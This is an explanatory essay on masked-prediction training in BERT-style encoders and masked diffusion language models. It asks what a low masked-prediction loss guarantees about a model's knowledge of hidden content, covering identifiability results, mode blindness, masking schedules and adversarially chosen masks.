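# Whether masked prediction teaches models reliable knowledge of hidden content

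## How masked prediction works and what it might teach

In masked prediction, a machine-learning model learns to fill in hidden parts of an example (words in a sentence, patches of a photograph, amino acids in a protein) from the parts left visible. The method became standard for language in 2018 with BERT, a text model from Google, and some of BERT's descendants now write text in addition to analysing it. Models trained this way fill gaps well, but it is harder to say whether they have reliable knowledge of the missing content, partly because people mean different things by "reliable knowledge" and often take evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

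The exercise comes from journalism research. Taylor (1953), in *Cloze Procedure*, proposed measuring how readable a passage is by deleting words, asking people to restore them and counting how often they succeeded. "Cloze" comes from "closure", the Gestalt psychologists' term for the tendency to see a broken circle as a whole one. Taylor chose the deletions mechanically, for example by removing every fifth word or using random numbers, whereas the examiner in an ordinary fill-in exam picks words that test particular points of knowledge. Matuschak, in notes on Taylor's "Cloze Procedure", complains that flashcard software has since blurred this distinction by using "cloze" for hand-picked gaps. The distinction matters because picking the gaps by hand makes the score depend on what the examiner wanted to test, so it no longer describes the passage as a whole.

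Researchers soon used the test to measure more than readability. Taylor (1956) reported in *Recent Developments in the Use of "Cloze Procedure"* that it also measured differences between readers in comprehension and knowledge, as well as the "entropy" of prose, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. Someone who restores few words may therefore be a weak reader, or may have a passage that nobody could restore. The same ambiguity arises with language models, where a formula can express it.

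### The BERT procedure

A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, and a word like "flightless" splits into "flight" and "less". The training is self-supervised, meaning that the correct answers come from the text itself. The trainer hides a token, and the model predicts it. Nobody has to label the text, so any large collection of text can be used.

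*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates masked prediction with the sentence "my dog is hairy". The training program first chooses 15% of the token positions at random. In a four-token sentence that is less than one position, but in a full-length BERT input of 512 tokens it is about 77. The chosen positions make up the mask, and the share of tokens in it is the masking rate. Suppose the program chooses the fourth token, "hairy".

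Next the program sets the model's input at that position using the 80/10/10 rule. With probability 80%, it replaces the token with a special symbol, [MASK], so the input reads "my dog is [MASK]". With probability 10%, it substitutes a random token, which might give "my dog is apple". In the remaining 10% of cases, it leaves the token unchanged, so the input reads "my dog is hairy".

The model then reads the altered sentence, with the words on both sides of each position available to it, and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary at each chosen position. The right answer is "hairy" in all three cases. Scoring uses the log loss, also called cross-entropy:

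$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid \tilde{x})$$

Here $M$ is the mask, $x_i$ is the original token at position $i$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the altered text. The loss at that position is 0.69 if the model gave "hairy" a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The program adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss slightly, then repeats the process with the next batch of text. Devlin and colleagues ran a million of these steps with 256 sequences in each batch, or about 40 passes over 3.3 billion words. They also trained BERT to tell whether one passage really followed another, but many later models were trained without this second task.

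Training includes random and unchanged tokens because [MASK] never appears when people use the model. A company that adapts BERT to sort customer reviews, for example, will feed it ordinary sentences. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that a model trained to predict only at [MASK] might not make predictions anywhere else. Under the 80/10/10 rule, any ordinary-looking token may be a prediction target and may be a random replacement, so the model has to use context to estimate what belongs in every position. Random replacements affect only 1.5% of all tokens, which Devlin and colleagues judged too few to do harm.

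Suppose a token has probability $p$ of belonging in a chosen position, given the other words, and random replacements are drawn uniformly from a vocabulary of size $V$. If the position displays that token, the chance that it is the original is about $p/(p + 1/V)$. For "hairy", with $p$ at perhaps one in a thousand, this is 97%. For "apple", at one in a million, it is 3%. A good predictor should therefore assign a high probability to "hairy" being the original and a low one to "apple", which requires some estimate of $p$. This is a sensible rationale for the rule, but *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2022) found that using [MASK] alone worked better on most tasks.

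### What the best possible predictor knows

Consider one gap and its visible context $c$, meaning everything the model can still see. Across all the texts in which that context occurs, each filler $v$ appears with some true frequency $P(v \mid c)$. If the model outputs probabilities $q(v)$, its expected loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_v P(v \mid c)\log q(v) \;=\; H(P) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, q)$$

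The first term is the entropy of the filler, which no model can reduce. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when $q$ equals $P$. Its average over texts and masks is the model's excess risk, the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor.

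The best predictor assigns each possible word its true probability, rather than only picking the most likely one. Suppose one word is right 70% of the time in a given gap and another is right 30% of the time. A model that assigns exactly those probabilities has an expected loss of 0.61. A model that assigns 99% to the more likely word and 1% to the other has the same top choice, but its expected loss is 1.39 because its loss is very large in the 30% of cases where that choice is wrong. Even assigning 50% to each word would give a lower expected loss, 0.69.

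Wettig and colleagues use "[MASK] Kong" as an example of a blank that a model can fill with "Hong" without reading any further. The best predictor would put nearly all the probability on "Hong" and a little on "King". For "She rolled a fair die and got a [MASK]", the best predictor gives each of the six numbers a probability of one sixth. It will be wrong five times in six, and its loss will be 1.79, which further training could not reduce because it has already learned everything it can from the visible context. For a model of this kind, "knowing the hidden content" normally means knowing how likely each filler is, rather than which one was there.

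Taylor's ambiguity applies here too, because a high loss can come from a poor model or from unpredictable text. The two causes are easy to separate for dice, but nobody knows the true frequencies for ordinary prose. Wettig and colleagues trained large BERT-style models at several masking rates and reported their perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss. It can be read as the number of equally likely options that would leave a predictor just as uncertain. The models' perplexity was 17.7 when the mask covered 15% of the tokens, 69.4 at 40% and 1,141 at 80%. Some of that rise is unavoidable, since a sentence missing four fifths of its words supports very few firm conclusions. The perplexities alone don't show how much of the rise is avoidable error.

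This picture of the ideal predictor depends on how the text is masked and how many gaps are filled at once. Gromadskii, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *IDRF* that the best prediction depends only on the visible tokens because the masking ignores what the tokens are. If a censor blacks out only names, the black bar is itself a clue, but a model trained only on random gaps has had no reason to learn it. When there are several gaps, the model outputs a separate distribution for each position, and answers that are good individually may not fit together. Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026), in *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, give the example of a model that fills two gaps in one step and produces "she sell", where "she sells" and "they sell" would both have been fine. Avoiding this requires knowing the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each complete text.

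### The contrast with next-token prediction

Most large language models are trained on next-token prediction instead. *Continuous diffusion language models* (Dieleman, 2026) describes them as generating text one token at a time, with each step predicting a token from the ones before it. The model can look only backwards, because if it could see the whole sentence, it would already see the word it had to predict. Devlin and colleagues therefore turned to masking when they wanted a model that reads in both directions. Next-token prediction gets a training signal from every token, while BERT gets one from 15%. It also gives the joint distribution directly, because the probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. Masked prediction covers many more questions. "My dog is hairy" provides four next-token problems, one per word, but 32 masked ones, since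 each of the four words could be the target with any combination of the other three visible. Perfect answers to all 32 would be consistent with one another, but an imperfect model's answers may not be.

Neither exercise is better for every purpose, and trainers sometimes combine them. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment by Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues in which next-token training followed by masked training produced better text-analysis models than masked training alone, using the same amount of computing. But in an experiment by Weller and colleagues, switching to the opposite exercise for 50 billion tokens did not close the gap between the two kinds of model.

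### Where masked prediction is in use

The models most directly based on BERT are text encoders, which turn a passage into numbers that other software can use to search, sort or score it. They are small and need little compute to run. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the best known, ModernBERT, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens at a masking rate of 30%. The paper lists semantic search, classification and the detection of toxic prompts among the uses for encoders, often alongside a much larger chatbot. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) adds the filtering of training data for other models. Its encoder was trained on a mix of texts with 5% and 50% of tokens masked, because low rates favoured classification and high rates favoured search. Performance on such tasks levelled off after 1 to 2 trillion tokens while the training loss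 kept falling, so further improvement at predicting masked tokens no longer made the model more useful for those tasks.

Masked diffusion models use the same training to generate text. Kuleshov and colleagues describe them as BERT with a random masking rate. For each training text the program draws a rate $t$ evenly between 0 and 1, masks each token independently with probability $t$, and scores the predictions with

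$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{z_t}\!\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,\in\,M}\log p(x_i \mid z_t)\right]$$

where $z_t$ is the partly masked text. A rate of $t$ hides a fraction $t$ of the tokens on average, and dividing by $t$ stops the heavily masked texts from dominating the sum. With this weighting the loss becomes an upper limit on the negative log probability that the model gives to the whole text, so training on gaps also trains the joint distribution. To write, the model starts from a sequence that consists entirely of [MASK], predicts every position, keeps a few of the predictions, and repeats with those now visible. Along the way it meets gaps of every size, including the extreme case in which it has nothing to go on.

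These systems have grown quickly. Kuleshov and colleagues list the LLaDA family at 8 to 100 billion parameters and NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion at 3 to 35 billion. A newer 8-billion-parameter model, iLLaDA, was trained on 12 trillion tokens. According to The Decoder's *ByteDance's "iLLaDA" is a diffusion language model that keeps up with Qwen2.5*, it averaged 63.9 points on a set of benchmarks, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, a next-token model of similar size, but fell ten points behind after both had instruction training. Some diffusion models for text don't use masks. Google's DiffusionGemma, described in *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (Thakoor, 2026), refines blocks of 256 tokens that begin as random tokens.

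Outside language, masked prediction works in much the same way, but with different masking rates. Wettig and colleagues cite 75% for images, 90% for video and around 50% for speech. The usual argument for such high rates in images and video is that their content is redundant, so a missing patch of sky looks much like the sky next to it. In biology, Kuleshov and colleagues describe ESM3, a masked diffusion model of proteins with up to 100 billion parameters, and Nucleotide Transformer, which was trained on more than a trillion tokens of DNA.

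### Three claims about what a model has learned

Someone who reports that one of these models "knows" the missing content could be making any of three claims.

1. The model predicts well on average over random masks. Its excess risk is small when masks come from the mask schedule, the probability distribution that supplied them in training. Training works on this quantity directly.
2. The model predicts well on every mask. That includes adversarially chosen masks, which somebody picks to make the model fail, perhaps after studying the text, the model or both. What counts is the excess loss on the worst mask, and a low average does not settle that, since rare failures barely move an average.
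3. The model has learned the intended concept, the property or rule that its designers wanted it to pick up.

The claim about concepts is different because it concerns how the model arrives at its answers. A designer who wants a model to learn grammatical agreement hopes that, in "The keys to the old cabinet [MASK] rusty", it will match the verb to "keys" and favour "are". A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will favour "is". In many English sentences the nearest noun is the subject, so the two rules give the same answer and produce the same loss. The nearest-noun rule is a shortcut, a cue that works on most training examples without the intended concept. Harder masks can expose it, but only in sentences where the two rules give different answers. If the data held no such sentences, a model using the shortcut could fill every mask correctly. A model may also have learned agreement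 well and still do badly at guessing surnames.

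## Proofs about what a low training loss guarantees

A model with a very low masked-prediction loss fills random gaps well on average. Whether it must also have the right joint distribution, meaning the right probability for each complete text, is a question that statisticians met long before BERT. In the 1970s Julian Besag studied data on lattices, such as crop yields across the plots of a field, where each plot resembles its neighbours. The probability of a whole field is hard to compute because it requires a sum over every possible field. Pseudolikelihood, the method that grew out of this work, avoids the sum by multiplying the probability of each value given all the others:

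$$\mathrm{PL}(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_{-i})$$

Here $x_{-i}$ stands for every value except $x_i$. The method amounts to masked prediction with one position hidden at a time. *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction* (Cai and Shi, 2026) describes BERT's loss as a masked counterpart of it.

With this approach, a model can fill every gap correctly and still be wrong about how common each text is. Suppose a corpus contains two texts, "Hong Kong" and "Buenos Aires", in equal numbers, and each mask hides one word. The visible word always determines the hidden one, so a model that gave "Hong Kong" a joint probability of 99% instead of the correct 50% could still fill every gap correctly, with an excess risk of zero.

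If the texts also include two rare mix-ups, "Hong Aires" and "Buenos Kong", each making up one text in a million, then every combination of the words has a positive probability, so the one-word predictions determine the joint distribution completely. Statisticians call the distribution identifiable from this task, since no other distribution reaches the lowest possible loss. In practice, though, a model that gives "Hong Kong" a probability of two thirds instead of one half has an excess risk of only about 0.00000013, because the only evidence against it is in the odds of the mix-ups. Real models never quite reach the minimum loss, so a useful guarantee has to cover models that come close.

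### Masks of every size

Moreno-Muñoz, Recasens and Hauberg (2023), in *On Masked Pre-training and the Marginal Likelihood*, proved that masked prediction recovers the full likelihood of a text if the masks come in every size. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\log p(x)=\sum_{m=1}^{N}\;\mathbb{E}_{|M|=m}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in M}\log p(x_i\mid x_{\text{visible}})\right]$$

where the expectation runs over all masks $M$ that hide exactly $m$ tokens. The proof starts from the chain rule, which writes the probability of a text as a product of one prediction per token, in any order. Averaging over all orders turns each step into a masked-prediction problem. When $m$ tokens are still missing, the next one in the order is equally likely to be any of the $m$, and the visible tokens are a random set of the others.

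For a two-word text, the masks that hide one word contribute $\tfrac12\log p(x_1\mid x_2)+\tfrac12\log p(x_2\mid x_1)$, and the mask that hides both contributes $\tfrac12\log p(x_1)+\tfrac12\log p(x_2)$. The four terms add up to $\log p(x_1,x_2)$. In the first version of the Hong Kong corpus, only the mask that hides both words penalises a model for wrong frequencies.

BERT always hides about 15% of the tokens, so its loss covers one term of the sum. Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues argue that this does little harm because the missing terms bias the likelihood estimate by an amount that stays constant during training, so training still maximises the likelihood. They tested the argument on a simple Gaussian model with ten variables, hiding 20% of them each time, and the true likelihood did rise to its maximum. In such a model, however, the same few parameters govern the predictions for every mask,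 so the model can learn from masks of one size how to predict for all the others. The Hong Kong corpus lacks this property, and training on it with a fixed mask size of one does not determine the frequencies, however long training lasts.

Their measurements on BERT are more informative about language. They summed the average log probability over masking rates from 1% to 99% on four text collections. The sum was about −5,300 for a network with random parameters and about −1,700 for the trained one. Training at a 15% masking rate clearly improved predictions at other rates too, though they remained poor when the mask covered most of the text. The comparison can't show how close BERT came to the best possible predictions, because nobody knows what those are for real text.

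### Recovering hidden states

The likelihood result concerns only the text, but designers often hope that a model will also learn latent variables, which explain the data but don't appear in it. In *Masked prediction tasks*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2022) asked when perfect predictions are enough to determine these variables. They studied hidden Markov models, in which a chain of unseen states generates the tokens. Each state sets the probabilities of the next state and of the token that appears. In a crude model of English, the states might be parts of speech, with a "noun" state that produces nouns and often leads to a "verb" state.

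The simplest task is to predict one token from one other, and it can fail to distinguish between models whose hidden states produce tokens differently. Take two hidden Markov models, each with three states and three tokens, a, b and c. In both, the state stays the same with probability 80% and moves to each of the other two with probability 10%. In the first model, each state has its own most likely token, which it produces with probability 5/9, and it produces each of the others with probability 2/9. In the second, each state has its own least likely token, which it produces with probability 1/9, and it produces each of the others with probability 4/9. After an a, both models give a 38.5% chance of another a in the next position and a 37.0% chance in the position after that, and they also agree on the chances of b and c.

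Liu and colleagues proved that this can happen even if a predictor learns four such tasks at once: the second token from the first, the first from the second, the third from the first, and the first from the third. In their construction the best predictions depend only on matrix products such as $OTO^\top$, where $O$ holds the token probabilities and $T$ the transition probabilities. For any rotation matrix $R$,

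$$OTO^\top=(OR)\,(R^\top TR)\,(OR)^\top$$

so rotating the token probabilities and adjusting the transitions to match leaves the product unchanged. Some rotations also keep every entry a valid probability, and they produce a different hidden Markov model with identical one-token predictions. Adding more one-token tasks adds more equations, but the same rotation can satisfy all of them.

Predicting two tokens jointly removes this freedom. In the example, given that one token is a, the chance that the next two are also a is 16.2% in the first model and 15.4% in the second. Liu and colleagues proved that the joint probabilities of any two of three adjacent tokens, given the remaining one, determine all the parameters except for the names of the states. They arranged these probabilities in a three-way table. A 1977 theorem by Joseph Kruskal guarantees that a table of this kind splits into factors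 in only one way, whereas a matrix usually splits in many.

The number of tokens predicted matters because separate predictions of the second and third tokens leave out how the two go together. A predictor can also get this information by seeing more text, since

$$p(x_2,x_3\mid x_1)=p(x_2\mid x_1)\,p(x_3\mid x_1,x_2)$$

A model that predicts the second token from the first, and the third from both, therefore has the joint probabilities. The failure comes from showing one token and hiding one, not from token-by-token prediction in general.

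The guarantee also depends on the data. If each hidden state produces vectors with a Gaussian distribution around its own mean, and the means have equal and known lengths, then a single one-token task is enough, because the way the prediction changes with the visible vector reveals the means. All these theorems assume a perfect predictor and certain regularity conditions on the hidden states. Liu and colleagues make no claim about nearly perfect predictors.

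Lee, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting What You Already Know Helps*, set a lower bar and asked only that training make it easy to read off a label. One of their examples is a collection of photographs of deserts, forests and seas, where a model predicts the background colour $X_2$ from the rest of the picture $X_1$. If the two parts are independent given the label $Y$, then the best prediction is

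$$\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid X_1]=\sum_y P(Y=y\mid X_1)\,\mathbb{E}[X_2\mid Y=y]$$

This is the average of the three scenes' typical colours, weighted by each scene's probability. If the typical colours are linearly independent, a linear formula can recover the three probabilities from a predicted colour. The number of labelled photographs needed to fit that formula is roughly proportional to the number of classes, and far smaller than the number needed to learn to classify pictures from scratch.

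Exact independence is rare. For example, the front of a building resembles the rest of it in style and window positions, which the label "building" does not capture. Lee and colleagues extended the result to such cases by adding more latent variables, with an error that grows with the remaining dependence. Their guarantee helps explain why masked prediction produces useful classifiers. It doesn't require the model to know how common deserts are overall, because the model can classify a picture that is plainly of a desert without knowing this.

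### How wrong a nearly perfect model can be

To measure the danger of near-perfect predictions, Cai and Shi define an identifiability modulus. Fix a data distribution $p$, a mask schedule and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The modulus is the largest error in the joint distribution that any model can have while its excess risk stays within the tolerance:

$$\mathfrak{A}(p,\varepsilon)=\sup\{\,d(p,q):\text{the excess risk of } q \text{ is at most } \varepsilon\,\}$$

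The usual choice for $d$ is total variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ assign to the same event. In the Hong Kong corpus with mix-ups, the modulus is zero at $\varepsilon=0$ but at least 1/6 at $\varepsilon=0.00000013$. The definition includes only models whose predictions all come from a single joint distribution, so the failures that follow don't result from contradictions between a model's predictions, though researchers have measured such contradictions in trained models.

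Li, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2024), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling*, had approached the problem from the other side, with an upper limit on the error. Their bound has the form

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\le C\times\text{excess risk}$$

where $C$ depends on the learned distribution and the masks. One way to understand $C$ is to imagine erasing a random block of a text, refilling it from the model's predictions, and repeating this many times. If the text soon wanders through everything the model can produce, $C$ is small. If it gets stuck among texts of one sort, $C$ can be enormous. With one word hidden, "Hong Kong" turns into something else about once in 500,000 refills, whereas hiding both words lets it become "Buenos Aires" half the time. Li and colleagues found that larger masked blocks also make estimation more efficient when there is plenty of data.

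Real corpora contain kinds of text that differ as sharply as the two city names. Cai and Shi call well-separated regions of the data "modes", and their main example has two, code and prose. They proved that a model can fill gaps almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about how common each mode is, which they call "mode blindness".

### Code and prose in numbers

Suppose that half of a corpus is code and half is prose. A model has learned perfectly what each kind looks like, but it gives code a probability of 75%. Its total variation error is 0.25. If it wrote texts from nothing, three quarters of them would be code. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's is

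$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.75}+0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.25}=0.144$$

How much this error raises the training loss depends on the visible context. By Bayes' rule, the model's odds of code are always three times the true odds. With nothing visible, the model gives code a probability of 75% instead of 50%. When the context includes a line such as "import numpy", the true odds are so high that tripling them hardly changes the prediction. The table shows the increase in loss if half the contexts point to code and half to prose, all equally strongly.

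| True probability of the kind the context points to | Model's probability of code, when the context points to code | Model's probability of prose, when the context points to prose | Average excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (nothing visible) | 75% | 25% | 0.144 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 75% | 0.057 |
| 99% | 99.7% | 97.1% | 0.0066 |
| 99.9999% | 99.99997% | 99.9997% | 0.0000007 |

The model is equally wrong about the joint distribution in every row. Cai and Shi account for the missing loss by splitting the error into a visible part and a hidden part:

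$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{visible}}\,\|\,q_{\text{visible}})+\text{excess risk on the hidden part}$$

In the 99% row, this becomes $0.144=0.137+0.007$. About 95% of the error is in the probabilities the model assigns to the visible contexts. Masked prediction conditions on the visible words and never scores their probability, so the training loss reflects only the remaining 5%.

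Doubt about the mode keeps the hidden part from vanishing. Cai and Shi measure that doubt by the average of $\beta(1-\beta)$, where $\beta$ is the true probability of code given the visible context. This average is 0.25 with nothing visible, 0.09 in the 90% row and 0.0099 in the 99% row. They proved upper and lower bounds on the excess risk, both proportional to this average times the divergence in the mode weights. The bounds hold for any mask schedule when there are two modes. With three or more, the total amount of doubt is not enough to guarantee that training provides information about every mode's frequency. For example, contexts might leave two modes impossible to tell apart while always identifying the third, and then training would provide no information about the third mode's frequency.

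The mode-blindness theorem describes what happens as contexts grow. It assumes that every sufficiently large set of visible tokens nearly always identifies the mode, with the remaining doubt falling exponentially in the number of tokens. If every mask leaves at least $v$ tokens visible, and $v$ is large enough for the assumption to apply, then there are constants $C$ and $c$ such that

$$\text{excess risk}\le C e^{-cv}\qquad\text{while}\qquad \mathfrak{A}(p,\varepsilon)\ge\frac{1-c_0}{2}$$

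for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ at or above that exponentially small level. Here $c_0$ is a lower limit on the share of each mode, and $C$ is at most $6/c_0^2$. For two equally common modes, $c_0$ can be one half, so the possible error stays at 0.25 or more while the excess risk shrinks towards zero. A similar result holds for more than two modes. It also implies that the constant in the type of bound that Li and colleagues use must grow exponentially with $v$ for such data.

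Cai and Shi calculated the effect exactly for sequences of 1,023 binary tokens, where each token indicates the mode correctly about 90% of the time. When the model gave one mode a weight of 75% instead of 50%, the excess risk was 0.144 with no tokens visible and about $4\times10^{-173}$ with 767 visible. The second value is too small to detect with any amount of data or computing power.

### Restoring the signal with heavier masks

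The remedy is to include some masks that leave the mode uncertain. Cai and Shi tested this in a simulation with sequences of 63 tokens. The correct mode weight was 50% and the model started at 40%, while its modeling of each individual mode was already correct and stayed fixed. They counted the gradient descent steps needed to halve the error in the weight.

When every mask left 31 tokens visible, the theory predicted 1.11 billion steps. After 100,000 steps, the weight had moved from 40% to 40.0006%. When 10% of the masks instead left a single token visible, the predicted time fell to 770 steps. It actually took 776 steps with exact gradients, and a median of 900 over five runs with random batches of 512 examples.

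The prediction of 770 comes from a short calculation. One visible token leaves a doubt of $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. Only a tenth of the masks are of this kind, so the average doubt is 0.009, and the masks with 31 visible tokens add almost nothing. Near the correct weight, each step removes a share of the error equal to the learning rate, here 0.1, times this average. The time to halve the error is therefore

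$$\frac{\log 2}{0.1\times0.009}\approx770$$

Even rare heavy masks help. With 0.3% of masks leaving one token visible, the error halved after about 26,000 steps.

This confirms the theory for a model with one adjustable number, but a real network has billions. Cai and Shi note that a network's design may rule out some of the wrong distributions the theorem allows, and they did not study how a network learns the modes and their weights together. The theorem shows that a low loss on lightly masked text would be poor evidence that BERT has the right proportions of code and prose, but it does not show whether BERT's proportions are wrong.

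In real text, the mode may also stay uncertain for longer than the theorem assumes. Cai and Shi trained simple classifiers to tell code from prose and German from English, using between 12 and 1,024 visible tokens. The estimates were dependable up to 256 tokens in most cases, and over that range the remaining uncertainty fell roughly in inverse proportion to context length. At that rate, doubling the context halves the training signal, which is much slower than exponential decay. The classifiers only approximated the true uncertainty, so the pattern could differ for better predictors or longer texts.

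### BERT's schedule and the diffusion schedule

BERT's masking schedule is about as little help in learning mode weights as the theorem requires, because about 435 of the 512 tokens in a full-length input always remain visible. Even if each token independently had a 15% chance of being hidden, the probability of hiding the whole text would be $0.15^{512}$, or about $10^{-422}$.

Because masked diffusion models draw the masking rate $t$ evenly between 0 and 1, their chance of hiding all $N$ tokens is

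$$\int_0^1 t^N\,dt=\frac{1}{N+1}$$

which is 1 in 513 for a text of 512 tokens. The chance that at most four tokens stay visible is 5 in 513, or about 1%. These heavy masks depend on rates very close to 1. Some trainers cap the rate to make training more stable, and a cap of 95% would reduce the chance of a full mask to about $8\times10^{-15}$.

Full masks have a special role because they leave no visible part in which an error could hide. Cai and Shi proved that if the schedule includes them with probability $\pi_0$, then

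$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)\le\frac{\text{excess risk}}{\pi_0}$$

for every data distribution and every model in their framework. They also proved that no schedule without full masks can offer a bound of this kind for all distributions, although particular distributions may not need them. The guarantee is weak in practice. With $\pi_0=1/513$, it limits the total variation error to 0.16 if the excess risk is 0.0001 for the whole hidden block. Once the excess risk passes 0.004, it sets no limit at all.

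The guarantee also assumes joint scoring, in which the loss is the log probability of the entire hidden block. BERT and masked diffusion models instead score each hidden token separately and add up the results. Under that rule, a full mask tests only how common each word is in each position. For the Hong Kong corpus, a model that drew the first and second words independently would have no excess risk on the full mask, even though half of its texts would be "Hong Aires" or "Buenos Kong". Cai and Shi show that a model built this way can be almost completely wrong about the joint distribution. Mode blindness still occurs under separate scoring, with an extra factor of at most $N$ in the bound on the excess risk.

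Masked diffusion escapes this problem by combining the full mask with masks of every other size. Because its loss divides by the masking rate $t$, a particular mask that hides $m$ of the $N$ tokens receives the total weight

$$\int_0^1\frac{1}{t}\,t^m(1-t)^{N-m}\,dt=\frac{1}{m\binom{N}{m}}$$

The loss averages over the $\binom{N}{m}$ masks of size $m$ and divides by $m$. This is the sum that Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues proved equal to the log-likelihood. If a model's predictions come from one joint distribution, its excess risk under this loss equals $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$, even though the loss never scores the hidden words jointly. The model that draws its two words independently has no excess loss on the full mask, but it does on the masks that hide one word.

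Without the division by $t$, a low enough loss would still guarantee a nearly correct joint distribution, because training would still include masks of every size. The weighting matters most for a model that can't fit the data perfectly, because it determines which errors training penalizes most.

An equality between the loss and the likelihood does not make errors in the mode weights easy to notice. The code-and-prose error adds 0.144 to the diffusion loss for a whole text. Spread over 512 tokens, that is 0.00028 per token, which would raise a perplexity of 20 to about 20.006. Someone monitoring the loss could easily miss the error, even though three quarters of the model's texts would be code.

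### Learning from a finite number of texts

These results compare a model with the true distribution, which is not available during training. In *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure*, Wu and Cai (2026) worked out how many training texts a masked diffusion model needs. Without assumptions about the data, the number can grow with $V^L$, the number of possible texts of length $L$ with a vocabulary of size $V$. They assumed instead that a mixture of hidden Markov trees approximates the data well. A hidden Markov tree is a hidden Markov model whose states branch like a family tree, so distant words can depend directly on a shared state. In a mixture, each text comes from one of several trees.

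For $R$ trees with $J$ hidden states each, Wu and Cai proved that the number of texts needed to bring the error in the generated distribution down to $\varepsilon$ is at most about

$$\frac{L\,K}{\varepsilon},\qquad K=R\,\big[LJ(J+V)+J^3\big]$$

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The trainer doesn't need to know the trees. Their guarantee covers what the model writes, so the network need not represent the hidden states themselves, and some concepts remain open even when the distribution is exactly right. It also doesn't require the model's predictions to agree with one another, because the order in which the model fills the gaps determines which predictions it uses. Filling several gaps at once adds a separate error, the kind that produces "she sell", and this disappears if the model fills one gap at a time.

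The theorem assumes that training finds the best network of a specially designed type, which ordinary training does not guarantee. The theorem's sample size is also large. For texts of 512 tokens, a vocabulary of 30,000, ten trees and 100 hidden states, $LK$ is about 8 trillion texts, before dividing by $\varepsilon$. That is far fewer than the $10^{2292}$ possible texts, but the 12 trillion tokens used to train iLLaDA would make only 23 billion texts of this length.

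## From random masks to adversarially chosen masks

A model with mode blindness fills almost every gap correctly but misjudges how common whole texts are. Another model might fill gaps well on average but fail badly on particular masks. Random masks rarely expose this second weakness, but an adversary can search for masks that do. The adversary's success depends on what they see before choosing a mask.

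A blind adversary fixes the mask before seeing the text, for example by choosing to hide the third, eighth and twentieth words of any passage. A reading adversary sees the text first and might hide its only date. An informed adversary sees both the text and the model, and can try masks until one makes the model fail.

Suppose each mask hides one token of a 100-token text, and the model answers wrongly at exactly one position in each text. A random mask covers that position 1% of the time, while an informed adversary covers it every time. If the model always fails at position 40, a blind adversary who happens to pick position 40 succeeds with every text, but if the errors are spread evenly across positions from text to text, any fixed choice succeeds only 1% of the time. A reading adversary can do better than 1% if the errors follow some pattern in the text, such as always falling on the rarest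 word.

### What an average error guarantees

Let $e(x,m)$ be the model's error on text $x$ with mask $m$, on any scale that never goes below zero, and let $\mu(m)$ be the probability of that mask in the mask schedule. The average error is

$$\varepsilon=\sum_m \mu(m)\,\mathbb{E}_x[e(x,m)]$$

No term in the sum is negative, so no single term can exceed the total. For any fixed mask, therefore,

$$\mathbb{E}_x[e(x,m)]\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu(m)}$$

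This limits what a blind adversary can do. A similar limit applies to an adversary who sees each text before choosing its mask. The largest error on a text is at most the sum of its errors over all masks, and each error has a weight of at least $\mu_{\min}$, the probability of the rarest mask, in the average. The expected worst error is therefore at most $\varepsilon/\mu_{\min}$.

In the one-token example, the bound is 0.01 divided by 0.01, or 100%. The informed adversary reaches it, so nobody can tighten the bound without knowing more about the model.

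The bound is uninformative for larger masks. There are about $2.5\times10^{17}$ ways to hide 15 of 100 tokens. If they are equally likely and the model fails on 1% of them, the upper bound on its worst-case failure rate is $2.5\times10^{15}$, far above the maximum possible rate of 1. The average failure rate would have to be below $4\times10^{-18}$ for the bound to fall below 1. Testing can't establish a rate that low, since a billion random masks without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below three in a billion.

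The bound is so weak because it treats every mask as unrelated to every other, while real weaknesses probably affect many masks at once. Suppose a model fails on some text whenever a certain group of tokens is hidden together. A random 15-token mask covers a given single token 15% of the time, a given group of five 0.004% of the time, and a given group of ten about twice in ten billion tries. Ten thousand random masks would expose the single-token weakness about 1,500 times, but they would have a two-in-three chance of missing the five-token weakness and would almost certainly miss the ten-token one. Random testing is therefore good evidence against weaknesses that depend on a few tokens, but poor evidence against those that depend on many.

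If the schedule never includes a mask, $\mu(m)$ is zero and there is no limit. A blind adversary can exploit this by hiding more than the model is used to. Sharir, Cohen and colleagues (2016), in *Tensorial Mixture Models*, trained a standard image classifier on handwritten digits with a quarter of the pixels missing at random. It was 98.9% accurate when tested with a quarter of the pixels missing, and 32.4% accurate with 90% missing. A copy trained with 90% missing scored 89.0% on the same 90% test, so most of the drop came from the change of schedule rather than from having fewer pixels.

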